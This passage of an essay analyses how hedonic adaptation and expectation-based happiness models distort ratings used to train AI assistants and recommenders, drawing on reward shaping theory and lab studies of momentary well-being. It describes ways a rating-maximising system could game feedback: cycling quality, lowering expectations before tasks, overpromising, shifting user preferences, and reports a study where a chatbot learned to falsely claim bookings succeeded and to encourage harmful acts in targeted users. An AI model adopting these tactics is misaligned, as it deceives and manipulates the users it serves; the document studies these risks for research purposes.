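The sums run over all periods from t = 0, and q_(−1) is the quality before the machine started, which it can't change. Total satisfaction therefore equals total quality times a positive constant, minus a fixed number, so the plan with more total quality always has more total satisfaction. The algebra is Kimball and Willis's.

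Suppose an assistant has a quality of 50, β is 0.9, and the machine can choose between a lasting improvement and a one-off treat:

| Plan | Quality | Signals | Discounted signals | Discounted quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting improvement | 60 from now on | 10, then 0 | 10 | 600 |
| One-off treat | 70 once, then 50 | 20, −20, then 0 | 2 | 520 |

The machine correctly chooses the lasting improvement because it counts the disappointment that follows the treat. If it counted only the first period, it would choose the treat, which scores 20 to the improvement's 10.

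Deadlines cause a different error. If the total stops at a last period, the quality in that period raises the signal but never becomes the standard for a later one. Kimball and Willis note in passing that this puts too much weight on the end. With β = 0.9, the last period gets ten times its proper weight. Without discounting, everything except the end cancels:

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T = q_T − q_0

Suppose developers score an assistant on its total rating over 30 days, with quality starting at 50. The assistant scores 10 if it holds quality at 60 throughout, but 11 if it holds quality at 20 for 29 days and raises it to 61 on the last day.

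Developers could instead maximise the average signal over an unlimited time, but then quality would stop mattering. The average over T periods is (q_T − q_0)/T, which shrinks to zero as T grows if quality stays within fixed limits. The average also goes to zero when adaptation is slower, because under the two-line rule the reference point moves by a × s_t each period, so the signals add up to its total movement divided by a. An assistant whose quality stays at 10 therefore gets the same long-run average as one that stays at 90, just as Daswani and Leike's well-informed agents all have an expected happiness of zero.

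Even with discounting and no deadline, the signal ranks only the futures open to one user from their current position. Kimball and Willis imagine having to give up a newborn child for adoption, either into today's world or into the world of fifty years ago. If people adapt completely, happiness data can't guide this choice. A machine that divides its effort among many users has a similar problem, because it can't identify from their ratings which of them are badly off.

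### Benefits that fade at different speeds

When adaptation is gradual, a lasting gain of 1 produces signals of 1, (1 − a), (1 − a)² and so on. Their discounted total is 1/(1 − β(1 − a)), while the gain itself has a discounted total of 1/(1 − β). Dividing one by the other gives the weight that total satisfaction puts on quality:

weight = (1 − β) / (1 − β(1 − a))

If the machine can affect only one good, this weight is the same for every plan and the ranking is still correct. The ranking can be wrong when a rating adds up several goods and people adapt to them at different rates.

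Suppose users keep noticing a friendlier tone for a long time (a = 0.1) but soon take faster answers for granted (a = 0.5). With β = 0.9, the weights are 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, for tone and 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, for speed. A lasting gain of 10 in either has a true discounted value of 100, but it adds 52.6 to total satisfaction if it is in tone and only 18.2 if it is in speed. The machine would therefore choose a gain of 10 in tone over a gain of 25 in speed, which adds 45.5.

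Looking further ahead prevented the mistake with the one-off treat, but here it makes the error larger. At β = 0.99 the ratio is 4.6, and as β approaches 1 it approaches 5, the ratio of the two adaptation rates. Only a machine that ignores the future would weight the two goods equally, and that machine would make the mistake with the treat.

Enjoyment seems to fade much faster for some goods than for others. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. In another, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by only 4.5 points in three days.

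Kimball and Willis show, more reassuringly, that in a simple version of their model, people who misjudge how fast they adapt still make the right decisions. But in that version, elation responds to news about a person's life as a whole, so the elation from every kind of good news fades in the same way. The distortion returns if elation from news about tone fades separately from elation from news about speed.

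### Six small gains and a large loss

So far, a gain and an equal loss have cancelled. With the value curve from prospect theory they may not. Suppose that quality rises by one unit in each of n periods and then drops back to where it began, and that the reference point is again last period's quality. Each small gain is worth 1. The single loss of size n is worth −2.25 × n^0.88 with Tversky and Kahneman's numbers. The cycle has a positive total when:

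n^(1 − exponent) > loss weight

This follows from the definitions alone, and the size of the unit doesn't matter because it cancels. Loss aversion makes the drop hurt more, but the curvature makes one big loss hurt less than many small losses that add up to the same amount. With an exponent of 0.5 and a loss weight of 2.25, six equal gains are enough to outweigh a single drop of the same total size, since 6 − 2.25 × √6 is about 0.49. A machine that repeats this cycle scores about 0.49 each time, while one that holds quality at the top of the cycle scores zero, even though it gives users a better service in almost every period and never a worse one.

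The number of small gains the cycle needs is very sensitive to the loss weight. With the exponent of 0.88, it is about 861, which makes the problem look remote. But it falls to 267 with the pooled loss weight estimate of 1.955, and to 10 with the lower pooled estimate of 1.31, so users who are less loss averse are easier to exploit in this way.

Kimball and Willis offer a possible reason for the curve's shape. If people work through news at a limited speed, and bad news takes more work, the discounted total of their feelings flattens for large gains and losses and is steeper for losses than for gains. They warn that this process may not produce enough curvature to match the evidence for prospect theory.

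The exploit also depends on users comparing today's service with yesterday's, so that each small improvement can please them however often the cycle repeats. Users who instead compare the service with what they expect would eventually anticipate both the improvements and the drop, and would react to neither.

### The bicycle that drove in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers met a similar problem in the 1990s, when they tried to speed up learning with extra rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward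 each time it headed towards the goal.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small numerical example. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If every step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns 2 in total and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes this, because a round trip then loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

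Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a theorem. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add this to the reward:

F = β × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole path the added terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting point, which the learner can't change. The best plan with the extra reward is therefore also the best plan without it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may lead to worse plans, unless the designer knows more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too.)

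A signal of change fits this form. By simple rearrangement:

q_t − q_(t−1) = (1 − β) × q_t + [β × q_t − q_(t−1)]

The bracketed term is a shaping term whose potential is quality, and the remaining term is a small reward for the level of quality. This is Kimball and Willis's result again. When β = 1, the reward for level vanishes and only the shaping term is left, so an undiscounted total depends only on the final quality.

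The theorem requires ratings to record declines as fully as improvements, but real signals may not do so. For example, a chatbot user whose service gets worse can't take back an earlier heart reaction. If people give hearts for improvements and stay silent about declines, a machine that maximises hearts over time has the same incentive as in the bicycle example, even without any curvature in how people feel.

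### Promising less

Happiness as prediction error also fits the form, because the temporal difference error is the reward plus a shaping term, with the person's expectations W as the potential. If the machine can't influence those expectations, maximising the discounted total of prediction errors leads to the same plan as maximising reward, even if the expectations are inaccurate. Very pessimistic users rate every plan higher, but they rank the plans in the same order. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping of this kind has the same effect on several learning algorithms as changing their initial value estimates.

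The signal is still useful when expectations are correct. Klassen points out that if the potential of each situation is the most reward anyone could still get from it, the best plan is worth zero from every starting point. Worse plans have negative values, so a learner can tell which plans are better.

All of this assumes that a user's expectation doesn't change between one rating and the start of the next task. Suppose instead that the assistant can lower it. A service is worth 10 in every period, β is 0.9, and the user correctly expects a discounted total of 100, so the prediction error is 10 + 90 − 100 = 0. Just before a task, the assistant warns the user that it will probably do badly, and the user's expectation falls to 80. The assistant then does the task as well as ever and the user's outlook returns to 100, so the prediction error is 10 + 90 − 80 = 20. The assistant can repeat this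 in every period and get a prediction error of 20 each time for the same service.

In general, lowering someone's expectations by D just before the rating in period t adds β^t × D to the total. If the user also gave a rating when warned, it would include a prediction error of −20, which would cancel the gain. The warning raises the total because no rating is taken at the moment of disappointment.

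Kimball and Willis argue that fully rational people would not keep falling for this. If you ask a friend to pass on good news at once and hold back bad news, you will soon learn to read silence as bad news, and on average you gain nothing. They think it could work when memory is imperfect, because someone who hoped for a lot but later remembers hoping for little gets both the hope and the pleasant surprise. People also seem to lower their own expectations when an outcome is near. They cite a study in which students were less confident about a test they were about to take than about one four weeks away, and another in which final-year students gave lower estimates of their first salary than younger students did.

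Some evidence suggests that expectations can also pull ratings the other way. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) describes an experiment in which three music recommenders of different accuracy predicted whether a listener would like the next song. A "like" prediction raised people's ratings of songs they disliked, and a "dislike" prediction lowered their ratings of songs they liked. For the same songs, "dislike" predictions led to lower ratings when the system was right 80% of the time than when it was right 20% of the time.

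If chatbot ratings follow this pattern, a trusted assistant would get higher ratings by overpromising. Training on ratings could push it to promise too much or too little, depending on which effect is stronger for its users. In both cases, it would earn higher ratings by changing how it describes the service, without improving the service.

### Mixing people with different standards

A reward model usually learns from many people at once and doesn't know what each of them expected. Suppose there are two kinds of user, demanding ones with a reference point of 70 and easygoing ones with a reference point of 40. Answers of type A have a quality of 60 for everyone, and answers of type B have a quality of 50. Because demanding users ask different questions, they provide 80% of the ratings for A and only 20% of the ratings for B:

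| Answer | Quality | Average reference point of its raters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 64 | −4 |
| B | 50 | 46 | 4 |

A reward model trained only on answers and ratings learns that B is better by 8, although A is better by 10 for every user. By the definition of the signal, the difference between two average ratings is the difference in quality minus the difference in the raters' average reference points. With more data, the model would only learn the wrong difference more precisely.

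Showing the answers to random users removes this bias, since users with the same mix of reference points then judge both. A would average 5 and B −5. But yes-or-no signals still lose information. Suppose half the users have a reference point of 40, the other half have one of 70, and everyone gives a thumbs-up to any answer that beats their own. Any answer with a quality between 40 and 70 then gets a thumbs-up from half the users, so the reward model can't distinguish an answer of quality 45 from one of quality 65.

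Adaptation can create such differences even among users who start out the same. Suppose two groups have the same standard, and one gets a better assistant. A year later, that group has a higher standard and gives its assistant neutral ratings. If developers compare those ratings with ratings from people who have just switched from a terrible assistant to a mediocre one, the mediocre assistant will look better.

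One response is to learn a separate model for each person, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends. This avoids confusing one user's standards with another's, but each model must still account for standards that change over time. The same paper warns that a system which knows someone's values and weak points is better at manipulating them. It describes "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards what suits the system and then appears to serve their wishes.

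### Simulated users who get bored

Curmei and colleagues simulated what happens when a recommender learns from people whose tastes respond to what it shows them. They represented a user's tastes and each piece of content as lists of numbers, or vectors. A rating was high when the two vectors pointed in the same direction. After each recommendation the user's tastes moved according to one or more of three rules:

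- Mere exposure: tastes move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the user has just seen.
- Operant conditioning: tastes move towards content that was better than the user's past average and away from content that was worse, by an amount that depends on the surprise.
- Hedonic adaptation: tastes drift back towards a fixed baseline, whatever the recommender shows.

The paper's version of hedonic adaptation has a fixed baseline, unlike the two-line rule. On its own, it returned users' tastes to their starting point under every recommender. Combined with the other rules, it kept tastes closer to that starting point.

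The rule based on surprise is closer to the models of prediction error. It produced cycles of enthusiasm and boredom when the recommender always chose the item with the highest predicted rating. The user liked an item more than expected, so their taste for it grew, and the recommender showed it again. Once the user's expectations caught up, a slightly disappointing rating weakened the taste, which lowered later ratings and caused more disappointment, until the user had lost almost all interest. Something else could surprise them and restart the cycle only after their expectations had fallen far enough. The cycles were faster when users gave more weight to recent ratings.

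Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature, and they did not test any of the models on data from a real recommender. The cycles may come from their choice of formula for surprise.

They also built a recommender that exploits mere exposure. A standard method picks items at random but favours those with higher predicted ratings, and for users with fixed tastes it gives the best possible trade-off between high ratings and variety. The new recommender used the same method but only offered items in the direction in which the user's tastes had just moved, which kept pushing users round in a circle. With fixed tastes it necessarily performed worse than the standard method. With changing tastes it scored better on both average rating and variety. A developer who checked only those two measures would have chosen the recommender designed to change users' tastes.

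A system can also change users' tastes without being designed to. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a common type of algorithm that estimates each user's preferences as if they were fixed, even though its recommendations keep changing them.

### Changing the person instead of the service

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this incentive in general. In its framework, an AI system's actions can change both the world and how a person evaluates it. That includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, so a moving reference point is a special case.

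Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible ways of evaluating things and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the best long-run average rating after the change is higher than the best one without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always cause the change.

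Adaptation weakens this incentive. Suppose leaving Bob alone is worth zero. If his new enthusiasm halved at every step, his ratings would be −100, 100, 50, 25 and so on. These add up to more than zero, so the system would still gain by converting him. If his enthusiasm disappeared after one step, the ratings would total zero and the system would gain nothing. If people adapt completely, the long-run average is zero with or without the change, so the theorem no longer applies. However, an assistant that can keep lowering expectations between ratings can raise the average again.

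Shorter planning horizons are not a reliable cure. In another of their examples, clickbait gets a high rating now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues therefore find no horizon that is safe in general. They go on to compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count:

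| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Rewards manipulation even over a single step |
| The person's at the start | Locks in views the person might have outgrown |
| The one the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help anyone improve on it |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often allows only inaction |
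| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One evaluation chosen as correct | Someone has to decide which one |
| Every possible one, since all must prefer the plan to inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues see standard reinforcement learning from human feedback as similar to using a person's evaluation at the end, because people compare answers after reading them. Using the evaluation at the start can still push people to change, though it seems safer. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the system encourages him to become one. Derek then hates the life, but the system keeps him in it because his earlier self wanted it.

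Retraining the reward model periodically doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because Bob, once converted, will ask for more conspiracy theories. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a reward model that developers keep updating as reward shaping that changes over time. Ng and colleagues' guarantee applies to a fixed potential, so it does not automatically cover this case.

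Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that developers should stop treating preferences as a fixed target. They propose modelling preferences in layers, from passing wants to lasting values, and controlling how an AI system influences each layer over time. They want people to endorse these changes on reflection, and they want limits on manipulation. This addresses the problem more directly, but someone still has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, since good teachers also change what their students want.

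Users may be able to partly protect themselves by changing how they click. In the model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a platform gains most from users who keep clicking the same way whatever it shows them, and least from those who click less and less. When the recommendations are far from their original opinions, users who don't adjust can end up worse off than if they had never used the platform.

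The clearest experimental evidence about language models comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Talking someone out of a trip is an extreme way of lowering expectations, since a user who no longer wants to go won't be disappointed that the booking failed.

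In another setting, users told the chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would barely show this behaviour.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that at least one of their settings was unrealistic. Still, the experiments show that ordinary training can produce these strategies within a few rounds in a model that almost never used them before. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

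## Laboratory experiments on expectation and momentary happiness

What a machine learns from ratings depends on whether people rate what they get, how it compares with what they expected, or some mixture of the two. The models discussed so far assume an answer, but experimenters have tried to measure it, first by recording from neurons in monkeys and later by asking people how happy they feel while they gamble for small sums.

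### Dopamine neurons and prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe experiments in which a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. Electrodes recorded single dopamine neurons, most of which behaved in the same way:

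- Before the monkey had learned the task, they fired a short burst just after the juice arrived.
- After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice.
- If the light came on but no juice followed, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment when the juice was due.

Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. An untrained monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces a prediction error of 1. For a trained monkey, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, which produces an error of 1, and the juice then produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. These are temporal difference errors, which Daswani and Leike later proposed as a definition of happiness.

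The match doesn't show that the monkeys felt happy when these neurons fired. In Schultz, Dayan and Montague's model, the error is a teaching signal used to correct the predictions that produced it, and engineers use the same algorithm in ordinary software. The neurons also fired at some new objects, at least for the first few presentations, and did not respond in this way to a puff of air on the hand. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, lists learning and emotion as separate effects of reward. Emotions are difficult to investigate in animals, as he notes, but people can at least report how they feel.

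### A happiness equation

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 26 people while each made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Prizes went up to £3. Every two or three choices, people moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise with their wealth. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be chance.

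Their equation for happiness after trial t is:

Happiness_t = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

The sums run over all trials j up to t. CR is the sure amount, if the person took it. If they gambled instead, EV is the average of the two possible outcomes, and RPE is the prediction error, the actual outcome minus that average. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a pound just won. On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings.

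Daswani and Leike give the fitted weights as 0.52 for sure rewards, 0.35 for expected value and 0.80 for prediction error, with happiness measured in standard deviations of each person's ratings. With these weights, the immediate effects of some simple trials are:

| Choice and result | Calculation | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a sure £1 | 0.52 × 1 | 0.52 |
| Gambles on £2 or £0, gets £2 | 0.35 × 1 + 0.80 × 1 | 1.15 |
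| Gambles on £2 or £0, gets £0 | 0.35 × 1 − 0.80 × 1 | −0.45 |
| Gambles on £0 or −£2, gets £0 | 0.35 × (−1) + 0.80 × 1 | 0.45 |

Getting nothing lowers happiness when the alternative was a gain of £2, and raises it when the alternative was a loss of £2.

For a gamble, the last two terms add up to 0.80 times the outcome minus 0.45 times the expected value. Lowering someone's expectation by £1 therefore lowers a rating taken before the result by 0.35 and raises one taken afterwards by 0.45. So an assistant that promises less gets a slightly higher total rating, even if users also give a rating when warned. If ratings depended only on prediction errors, the two effects would cancel out. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that airlines could use a similar tactic, since news of a one-hour delay should please the average passenger who first heard that there was a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, though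 they add that this might have other drawbacks for the airline.

Rutledge and colleagues conclude that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, not how well they are going. Taken literally, however, their equation allows a lasting effect of level. A sure £1 involves no prediction error as they define it, yet it still adds 0.52. If someone received a sure £1 on every trial, the effects would build up to 0.52 / (1 − 0.61), or about 1.33, and stay there. With a sure £2, they would settle at twice that.

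We can't rely on this result, because the offers changed unpredictably from trial to trial. A good guaranteed offer was itself a pleasant surprise, and nobody received the same amount long enough to get used to it.

The brain scans linked the ratings to prediction error only loosely. Activity in the ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, rose with expected value and prediction error during the gambles, and was correlated with later happiness ratings. When the happiness question appeared, though, the answer was correlated with activity in the right anterior insula but not in the ventral striatum. Rutledge and colleagues also found no significant evidence that striatal activity mediated the effect of events on happiness, and they cite a study in which a drug that boosts dopamine did not change the overall mood of healthy volunteers.

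To test the equation on more people, they released a phone game in which players made 30 choices for points instead of money and rated their happiness 12 times. The game drew 18,420 players. When they split the players into 92 groups, all three weights were positive in every group, and prediction error had a larger weight than expected value in all but one.

### Would plain reward explain the ratings as well?

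A positive weight on prediction error doesn't show that a model without it would do worse. Daswani and Leike reanalysed the phone data, leaving out 762 people whose ratings never changed. For each remaining person they calculated the correlation between the actual ratings and the predictions of three models, and then averaged:

| Model | Mean correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Sum of past rewards, with older ones counting less | 0.59 |
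| Rutledge and colleagues' equation | 0.60 |
| Temporal difference error | 0.56 |

Adding loss aversion to the last model raised its correlation to 0.60. Daswani and Leike call the test inconclusive. The average expected outcome of a trial was only 5.5 points, while a single trial could bring a gain or loss of up to 220. Subtracting an expectation close to zero barely changes the reward, so the two accounts make nearly the same predictions. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to give people the same reward when they expect different amounts.

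One of Rutledge and colleagues' smaller experiments comes closer to this. They hid half of the gamble results from 21 people to separate the effect of an expectation before the result from its effect afterwards. Once people saw a result, their happiness rose with the amount they received and fell with the amount they had expected, as the prediction error account requires. Choosing a promising gamble also made people happier, even if they never learned how it turned out.

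In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) independently repeated the original experiment with 50 people, after registering their main analysis in advance. They again found positive weights for all three terms, with a larger weight for prediction error than for expected value. They then compared nine models. Overall, the original equation explained 50% of the variation, a model with rewards but no expectations explained 43%, and two more complicated versions of the equation did slightly better than the original. The original equation was the best model for 26% of participants, and the model without expectations was best for 20%.

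In the study by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, the average forgetting factor was 0.81 instead of 0.61, so a pound won five trials earlier kept about 35% of its effect on ratings. They suspect this was because they kept total earnings on the screen for most of the session. If so, how quickly the effect of past winnings fades depends partly on what participants see on the screen.

Other tasks have given conflicting results. The preprint *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* describes an earlier study in which people's feelings during a perceptual task depended on how easy they expected a trial to be and how easy it was, but not on the difference between the two (the prediction error). The preprint reports that only prediction errors mattered once the task was changed and the analysis counted surprises about whole blocks of trials as well as single trials.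 So whether surprise appears to explain feelings can depend on which expectations the experimenter measures.

### When the size of the prize stops mattering

In the gambling task, a bigger reward usually means a bigger surprise. Blain and Rutledge (2020) separated the two in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, using a game in which 75 people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. Each car's prize was shown on the screen and changed at random, so people only had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. In the stable version, one car won 80% of the time throughout, while in the volatile version, the car more likely to win switched every 20 races.

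Blain and Rutledge compared two kinds of prediction error. The first is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the person's estimated probability of winning, regardless of the prize. The second is the number of points won minus the number expected. The first explained 50% of the variation in happiness in the stable version and 44% in the volatile one, while the second explained 38% and 39%. Adding the estimated probability of winning as a separate term raised the figures for the first to 58% and 62%.

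But the size of the prize did affect people's choices. When the car that was less likely to win had a large enough prize to be the better bet, people chose it in 61% of cases in the stable version and 76% in the volatile one. If one car has an 80% chance of winning 10 points and another has a 20% chance of winning 60, the first is worth 8 points on average and the second 12. A machine that maximised happiness ratings in this game would still pick the first car, because people were happier when they won and the size of the prize made little difference to how happy they were.

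Blain and Rutledge think happiness tracks whatever people need to learn, and expect it to track prize sizes in a game where players have to learn them. This fits Rayo and Becker's view of happiness as a tool for making good choices. But a much simpler model that counts only recent wins and losses explained 57% and 63% of the variation in happiness in the two versions of the game, about as much as the best model with expectations. More detailed comparisons favoured the model with expectations in the stable version and neither model in the volatile one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that happiness did not depend on prize sizes than that it depended on surprise.

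It also shows that a rating can fade because expectations catch up or because feelings about past events wear off. People's estimates of the odds moved about three times as fast in the volatile version as in the stable one, with average learning rates of 0.47 and 0.16. Their feelings about past races did not fade any faster, with forgetting factors of 0.63 and 0.59. The two-line rule has only one adaptation rate, so a developer who estimated it from fading ratings might confuse users whose expectations are catching up with users who are getting over a good or bad moment.

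### First impressions and other people's luck

A forgetting factor below 1 gives the most weight to recent events. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (Keren, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that gives more weight to early ones. In this model, people expect the average of everything they have received so far, and these expectations add to their mood. Early results get more weight because they are included in more of these averages.

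This model predicted people's next mood ratings better than the standard model in random games, in games with long runs of good or bad surprises, and in adaptive games, which adjusted the surprises to each player. The advantage was small in the random games, with a median squared error of 0.0165 against 0.0171, and larger in the adaptive games, at 0.0137 against 0.0160. A chatbot that starts a session badly may therefore get lower ratings long after its answers have improved.

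Ratings can also depend on what happens to someone else. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (Gädeke, Willems and colleagues, 2026), people gambled for themselves and a partner. The basic happiness equation explained 33% of the variation in happiness ratings in one study and 37% in the other. People were less happy when their partner got the worse outcome, especially if they had made the choice themselves. A user might similarly give an assistant a low rating because they feel guilty about a decision they made with its help.

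### Exam grades

Most of these results come from single sessions with prizes of a few pounds or points, and from one question about happiness. People may also interpret that question differently. Daswani and Leike fitted a forgetting factor to each phone player and found that most of the values were very close to 0 or 1. They suggest that people were unsure whether to report how they felt at that instant or how the game had gone so far.

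University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020) describes a test with higher stakes, in which William Villano and colleagues compared university students' emotions with their final exam grades and the grades they had expected. Prediction errors (the differences between actual and expected grades) affected the students' emotions much more strongly than the grades themselves did. Unhappiness after a disappointing grade also lasted longer than happiness after a pleasing one, which fits Strahilevitz and Loewenstein's proposal that people adapt faster to improvements. Experimenters can't assign expectations about real exams at random, though, so students who expected too much may have differed in other ways from those who expected too little.

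*Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) reports that, in later work, Villano and colleagues found students were more likely to revise their expected grades after a good surprise than after a bad one. If users of an AI assistant do the same, uneven quality will lower their ratings. Suppose half of an assistant's answers have a quality of 65 and half 85. A user's expectation moves 40% of the way towards an answer that is better than expected, but only 10% of the way towards one that is worse. The expectation will settle at around 81, where the upward and downward moves balance. The average quality is 75, so the average rating, which is quality minus expectation, is −6. An assistant with a constant quality of 70 would get an average rating of zero, although its answers are worse on average.

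Many people may instead learn faster from bad surprises. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* that this could explain why most people are in a fairly good mood and dislike risk. Their expectations would then settle too low, and they would give an assistant of uneven quality higher ratings than a steady one with the same average quality.

### Choices that depend on where people learned them

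A side-by-side comparison avoids the problem of moving standards only if the person evaluates both options afresh. If they learned the value of each option in a different setting, each value may include its own reference point, and the two no longer cancel:

(q_A − r_A) − (q_B − r_B) = (q_A − q_B) − (r_A − r_B)

In experiments by Sophie Bavard, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people first learned about options in fixed pairs and later chose between options from different pairs. Suppose the options in a rich pair pay 7.5 and 2.5 points on average, and those in a poor pair pay 0.75 and 0.25. If people remember each option's payoff relative to the average of its pair, the worse rich option has a value of 2.5 − 5 = −2.5 and the better poor option has a value of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Someone choosing between these two would pick the poor option and lose 1.75 points on average. People often made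 this kind of mistake, even though judging options relative to their pair had helped them choose well within it.

Mood can have a similar effect. Eldar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to play one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 in an unrelated prize draw, and then learned to play a second set with similar chances of winning. When people who described their emotions as unstable later chose between the two sets, those who had won the draw preferred the second and those who had lost preferred the first. Someone who first used one chatbot on a good day and another on a bad day might be biased in the same way when comparing them.

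### Remembered pain and expected losses

People who rate a whole episode afterwards often follow the peak-end rule, which *Current Mood vs. Recalled Impacts of Current Moods after Exposures to Sequences* describes as averaging the most intense moment and the final one. The colonoscopy patients' ratings fitted this rule.

Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and others found in 1993 that neglecting an episode's length can also affect choices. They asked people to hold a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt but usually less. When asked which trial to repeat, most people chose the longer one. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and 6 for the extra 30 seconds. The peak-end rule scores the short trial 8 and the long one 7, although the long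 trial contains all the pain of the short one and more.

Rutledge and colleagues' equation gives no extra weight to peaks, but they note that their small prizes produced no strong ones. A machine would misjudge which cold-water trial was worse if it used a single rating at the end or the person's choice about which trial to repeat, but not if it added up ratings from every few seconds.

People also mispredict how they will feel. In a 2006 study, Deborah Kermer and colleagues asked people to predict how they would feel about winning or losing money in a gamble. People expected a loss to affect them more than a gain of the same size, but when they lost, it hurt less than they had predicted. Kermer and colleagues concluded that loss aversion appears more in people's forecasts than in their experience. In the car-racing game, losing did affect happiness more than winning, but people won most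 of their races, so losses were also more surprising than wins.

If felt losses weigh about the same as felt gains, a machine can exploit ratings more easily than estimates of loss aversion from choices suggest. With a loss weight of 1 and Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, the cycle of small improvements and one large drop needs only two improvements to produce a net gain, of 2 − 2^0.88, or about 0.16. However, this calculation counts each change only once. If disappointment outlasts pleasure, as it did for the students, the drop would lower more later ratings than each improvement raises, and could cancel the gain.

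## Surveys and field experiments on lasting changes

Laboratory games can't show how people feel about a change that lasts for years, so researchers have studied people who lost a job, became disabled, married, lost a spouse, moved into a better house or won a large prize. People seem to adapt almost completely to some of these changes and only partly to others, and the estimates depend heavily on the method.

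### The lottery study of 1978

The most famous evidence for adaptation comes from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, average happiness was 4.00 for the winners, 3.82 for the controls and 2.96 for the accident victims. The winners took significantly less pleasure in everyday events than the controls did. Brickman and his colleagues thought that ordinary pleasures seem dull next to a big win, and that people get used to the new pleasures the money buys.

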